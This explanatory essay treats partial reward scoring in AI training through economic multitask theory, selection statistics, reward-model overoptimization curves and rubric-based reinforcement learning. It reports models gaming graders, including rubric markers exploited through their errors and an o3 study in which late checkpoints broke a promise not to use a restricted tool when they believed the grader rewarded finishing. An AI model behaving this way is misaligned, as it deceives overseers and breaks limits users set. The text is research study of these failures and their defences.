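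Together, these results suggest that the abilities no checker scored are lagging rather than being lost. Models have improved at at least some open-ended professional work, but they still fall short of what an employer or a conference would accept. It is harder to establish whether this work is falling further behind their performance on checkable tasks, partly because the answer depends on the scale. A model that scores 98% on a checkable mathematics benchmark can gain at most two more points, so any larger rise on open-ended work would appear to narrow the gap, even if the model's mathematical ability were still improving quickly. A convincing test would give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks, graded by people who don't know which model did the work, alongside checkable tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research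 evaluations regularly with newer models, which would provide part of that evidence.

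## Why scoring part of the work can help, do nothing or harm

Rewarding part of the work has had very different effects on the rest. When Huan and colleagues used RLVR to train a model on mathematics answers, its scores on other subjects held steady or rose. Mao and colleagues rewarded an image model for legible text, and people found its pictures less attractive. Simple mathematics from economics and statistics helps explain when to expect each result.

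### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied how employers should pay people whose jobs have several parts. Suppose a programmer divides effort between making code pass its tests, $t_1$, and keeping it readable, $t_2$. The employer can measure only the first, and pays a bonus of $b$ for each unit of it. Effort costs the programmer $C(t_1,t_2)$ in time, tiredness and boredom, so the programmer chooses the efforts that maximize

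$$
b\,t_1-C(t_1,t_2).
$$

At the best choice, a little more of either effort would add as much to cost as to pay. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the rates at which cost rises with each effort, this means $C_1=b$ and $C_2=0$. The programmer may still work on readability under the second condition, since many people take some care over their work without a bonus, and $C_2=0$ is the point where further care would become a burden.

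If the employer raises the bonus by a small amount $db$, both conditions must still hold, so

$$
C_{11}\,dt_1+C_{12}\,dt_2=db,\qquad C_{12}\,dt_1+C_{22}\,dt_2=0 .
$$

The second equation gives $dt_2=-(C_{12}/C_{22})\,dt_1$. Substituting this into the first gives $dt_1/db=C_{22}/(C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2)$, and therefore

$$
\frac{dt_2}{db}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}.
$$

The denominator is positive if the cost function curves upward in every direction, so the sign of the fraction depends on $C_{12}$, which measures how much extra work on the tests raises the cost of extra work on readability. If the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and readability falls. If each makes the other easier, perhaps because tidy code is easier to debug, $C_{12}$ is negative and readability rises.

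For a numerical example, take the cost function

$$
C=\tfrac12(t_1-4)^2+\tfrac12(t_2-4)^2+k\,(t_1-4)(t_2-4),
$$

where $k$ is $C_{12}$. Without a bonus, the programmer puts 4 units of effort into each task. The table shows what happens with a bonus of 3.

| Case | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Value if both count equally | Value if readability counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
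| Bonus, tasks compete ($k=0.5$) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Bonus, tasks are independent ($k=0$) | 7 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Bonus, tasks support each other ($k=-0.5$) | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

Even when the tasks compete, the bonus can improve the work as a whole. In this example, it helps if a unit of readability is worth less than twice as much as a unit of work on the tests, makes no overall difference at exactly twice, and does harm above that. The theory can therefore account for a fact that Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain: employers sometimes pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

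### What cost can mean for a trained model

Limits on length or space can make two goals compete, even though a language model doesn't get tired. If a response has a maximum length, words used to check the answer leave fewer for explaining it. In a picture, huge lettering leaves less room for the street scene around it.

The KL penalty is the closest match to the economists' cost, because training subtracts it from the reward. Let $s$ be the checker's score for an attempt, $q$ an unscored quality such as clarity, and $b$ the weight on the score. By the earlier formula for the ideal penalized model, training multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to $e^{bs/\beta}$. Differentiating the average of $q$ at $b=0$ gives

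$$
\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{db}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)}{\beta}.
$$

The covariance is positive if the original model's higher-scoring attempts also tend to be clearer. For small changes, this result matches the formula for $dt_2/db$, with the KL penalty as the cost.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem pass the checker. The passing attempts average 6 out of 10 for clarity and the failing ones 5, so the overall average is 5.5. Training the model to produce only the passing kind raises average clarity to 6, although the training didn't reward clarity. If the passing attempts averaged 5 and the failing ones 6, the same training would lower average clarity to 5. If both averaged the same, it wouldn't change.

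Developers could estimate this covariance before training by having people rate a sample of passing and failing attempts. The estimate would become less useful during training as the model's attempts became less like those in the sample. Training can also change how hard each part of the work is. A model that learns to plan an argument may produce both right answers and clear explanations more easily. The economists' version also assumes that the employer measures real work, but a checker can reward false passes too.

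### Picking work by an imperfect score

Training on a checker, or generating many attempts and keeping the one with the highest score, amounts to selecting work by an imperfect measure. Suppose the score and the true quality are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line plus random scatter. If $r$ is their correlation, and $S$ and $Q$ are score and quality in standard deviations from their averages, then

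$$
Q=r\,S+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;E ,
$$

where the scatter $E$ averages zero and is independent of the score. Work that scores $z$ standard deviations above average therefore has an expected quality of $r\cdot z$.

A score for part of the work can correlate weakly or strongly with the quality of the whole. If quality is the sum of ten equal and independent parts, a checker that scores $m$ of them perfectly has a correlation of $\sqrt{m/10}$ with the whole. The correlation is about 0.3 for one part and about 0.9 for eight. The table compares these two correlations for work that scores two standard deviations above average.

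| | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality, in standard deviations above average | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Chance that the work is below average quality | 26% | Under 0.01% |
| Correlation within the top-scoring tenth of all work | 0.13 | 0.65 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a case in which the score equals quality plus independent noise. If $r$ is the correlation between score and quality, the share of any rise in the score that reflects better quality is $r^2$, or 9% when $r$ is 0.3 and 81% when it is 0.9. The rest comes from selecting work whose noise happened to raise its score.

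On this account, a positive correlation always helps, a correlation of zero does nothing and a negative one does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in the score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

The account's weakness is that it treats $r$ as fixed. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is partly a statistical effect, because scores vary less among the highest-scoring work, which weakens the correlation even if the underlying relation hasn't changed. That may help explain why benchmark rankings of the best systems often differ from people's rankings.

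A bigger problem is that optimization produces work unlike the work used to measure the correlation. Suppose a model's explanations are 100, 200 or 300 words long and readers rate them 1, 2 and 3, so length and rating are perfectly correlated. But if ratings peak at 4 for 400 words and then fall by half a point for each additional 100 words, a model trained to write longer explanations would be rated 0 by the time it reached 1,200 words, lower than any rating it had at the start.

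Sometimes the measured feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be better only because they tend to be more informative. If so, rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no more informative.

### When more optimization makes the work worse

Gao and colleagues measured how far this can go, using models from the GPT-3 family. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized answers for a small model's score and tracked the gold score.

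They used two methods of optimization, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-c\log d).
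$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $c$ were zero, the gold score would rise in a straight line with $d$, much as we would expect from selection with a fixed correlation. The term with $c$ bends the curve down, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller $c$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2c)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $a=1$ and $c=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak is at about $n=147$. A developer who kept the best of 1,000 answers would get a higher reward but slightly worse answers than one who kept the best of 147. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{a/c-1}$.

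The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty had no more effect than stopping training early, unlike the penalty in Liu and colleagues' image experiment.

Later work supports the general pattern but not one universal curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

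Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the expected gain is at most

$$
\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} ,
$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others.

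Suppose 1% of answers are relevant and a developer has 10,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 5.3, so allowing a divergence above 5.3 can't raise the maximum gain. A hundred times as much data raises the logarithm to 9.9 but the maximum gain by only 37%. In the researchers' experiments, the best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward, and they used another AI model as the gold standard.

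In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a small language model to answer medical questions. A second AI model marked each answer against a list of criteria. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini did the marking, the reward kept rising, but the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did the marking, that score was still rising when training ended.

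Decline is therefore not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The reward can rise in all of them, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to identify the curve and find the peak.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

The multitask theory assumes that workers know what they are paid for. But Gao and colleagues' language models were probably too weak to work out how to manipulate their reward, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

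Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models act on beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their work, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call this *reward-seeking*, which is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a reward-seeking model that could reward hack by cheating on a programming test but doesn't, because it expects the grader to notice. A simple game-playing program that finds an unintended way to score points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader.

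When a grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, and another learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it believes graders prefer, the model is following graders' preferences rather than users'.

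The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often on average, although the trend varied between tests.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, or the reverse.

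| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

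These results may not apply to models that have also had safety training, or to other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the study using published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

The variety of the training tasks may be one reason for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

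Suppose a training run rewards 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, and at most 10 times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every kind can be rewarded up to 10,000 times in both cases. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety similarly lets reward-seeking take over, even if it is very rare at the start.

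Varied training should also favor the general strategy of working out what the user wants and doing it. This strategy and aiming to satisfy the checker earn the same reward wherever the checker's verdict matches the user's. On tasks where the checker passes work the user would reject, a model that aims to satisfy the checker can earn more. Varied training could therefore help skills carry over to new tasks while also making a model more likely to neglect whatever it predicts won't be scored.

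### Scoring more of the whole

An obvious remedy is to score more of the qualities people care about. On the selection account, this raises the correlation between score and quality, and on the multitask account, it leaves fewer unscored tasks for the scored ones to crowd out. Developers can write a list of criteria for each task, called a *rubric*, and have an AI model mark the work against it. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause and listing the symptoms that need urgent care.

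*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a language model trained to write research plans, with rubrics as the reward. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70.0% of judgments, give or take 5.3 points. The average score they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the share of rubric items they marked as satisfied rose from 73.8% to 79.8%.

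This is better evidence of transfer than most training experiments offer, because experts judged complete plans from before and after training. But the overall score improved only modestly, and the experts marked the rubric items leniently. They also judged only the plans, not the research that would come from following them, and a plan that meets every criterion can still fail when someone tries it.

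A smaller study, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), found weaker evidence of improvement. Evaluators compared research reports from a rubric-trained model and a rival without knowing which model wrote which. The rubric-trained model won 12 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 8. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favorable would happen about a quarter of the time, and the researchers treat the comparison only as a consistency check.

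Mahmoud and colleagues found two kinds of reward hacking in their rubric experiments. One came from marking errors. Before training, the marker, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria on medical answers. At the start of training, a panel of three stronger AI models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the marker had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. These later figures cover only new credits, so they can't be compared directly with the 10%, but their rise shows that the model being trained increasingly gained reward from the marker's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B as the marker, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits, with no upward trend.

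The mistakes were mostly simple. If a criterion asked for a diagnosis and the reason for it, the marker might accept the diagnosis alone. It also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right general topic. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) reproduced this kind of hacking by giving an AI marker known biases, so they could study when a model begins to exploit them.

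More accurate marking didn't solve the other problem, the rubrics' omissions. Even when a model was trained with the stronger marker, only AI judges that used the rubric preferred its answers. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that reward including something, and a model can meet more of those by writing more. The multitask theory predicts this result when scored and unscored qualities compete. No people judged these answers, so the result is weaker evidence about human preferences than the study of research plans.

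Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel of judges. They measure how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it would probably miss any quality that the rubric omits.

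*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other defenses. One randomly drops some criteria at every training step, which makes any single loophole less reliable but can't add a missing criterion. The other, *RubricArmor*'s own method, tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, which could add missing criteria for accuracy or brevity.
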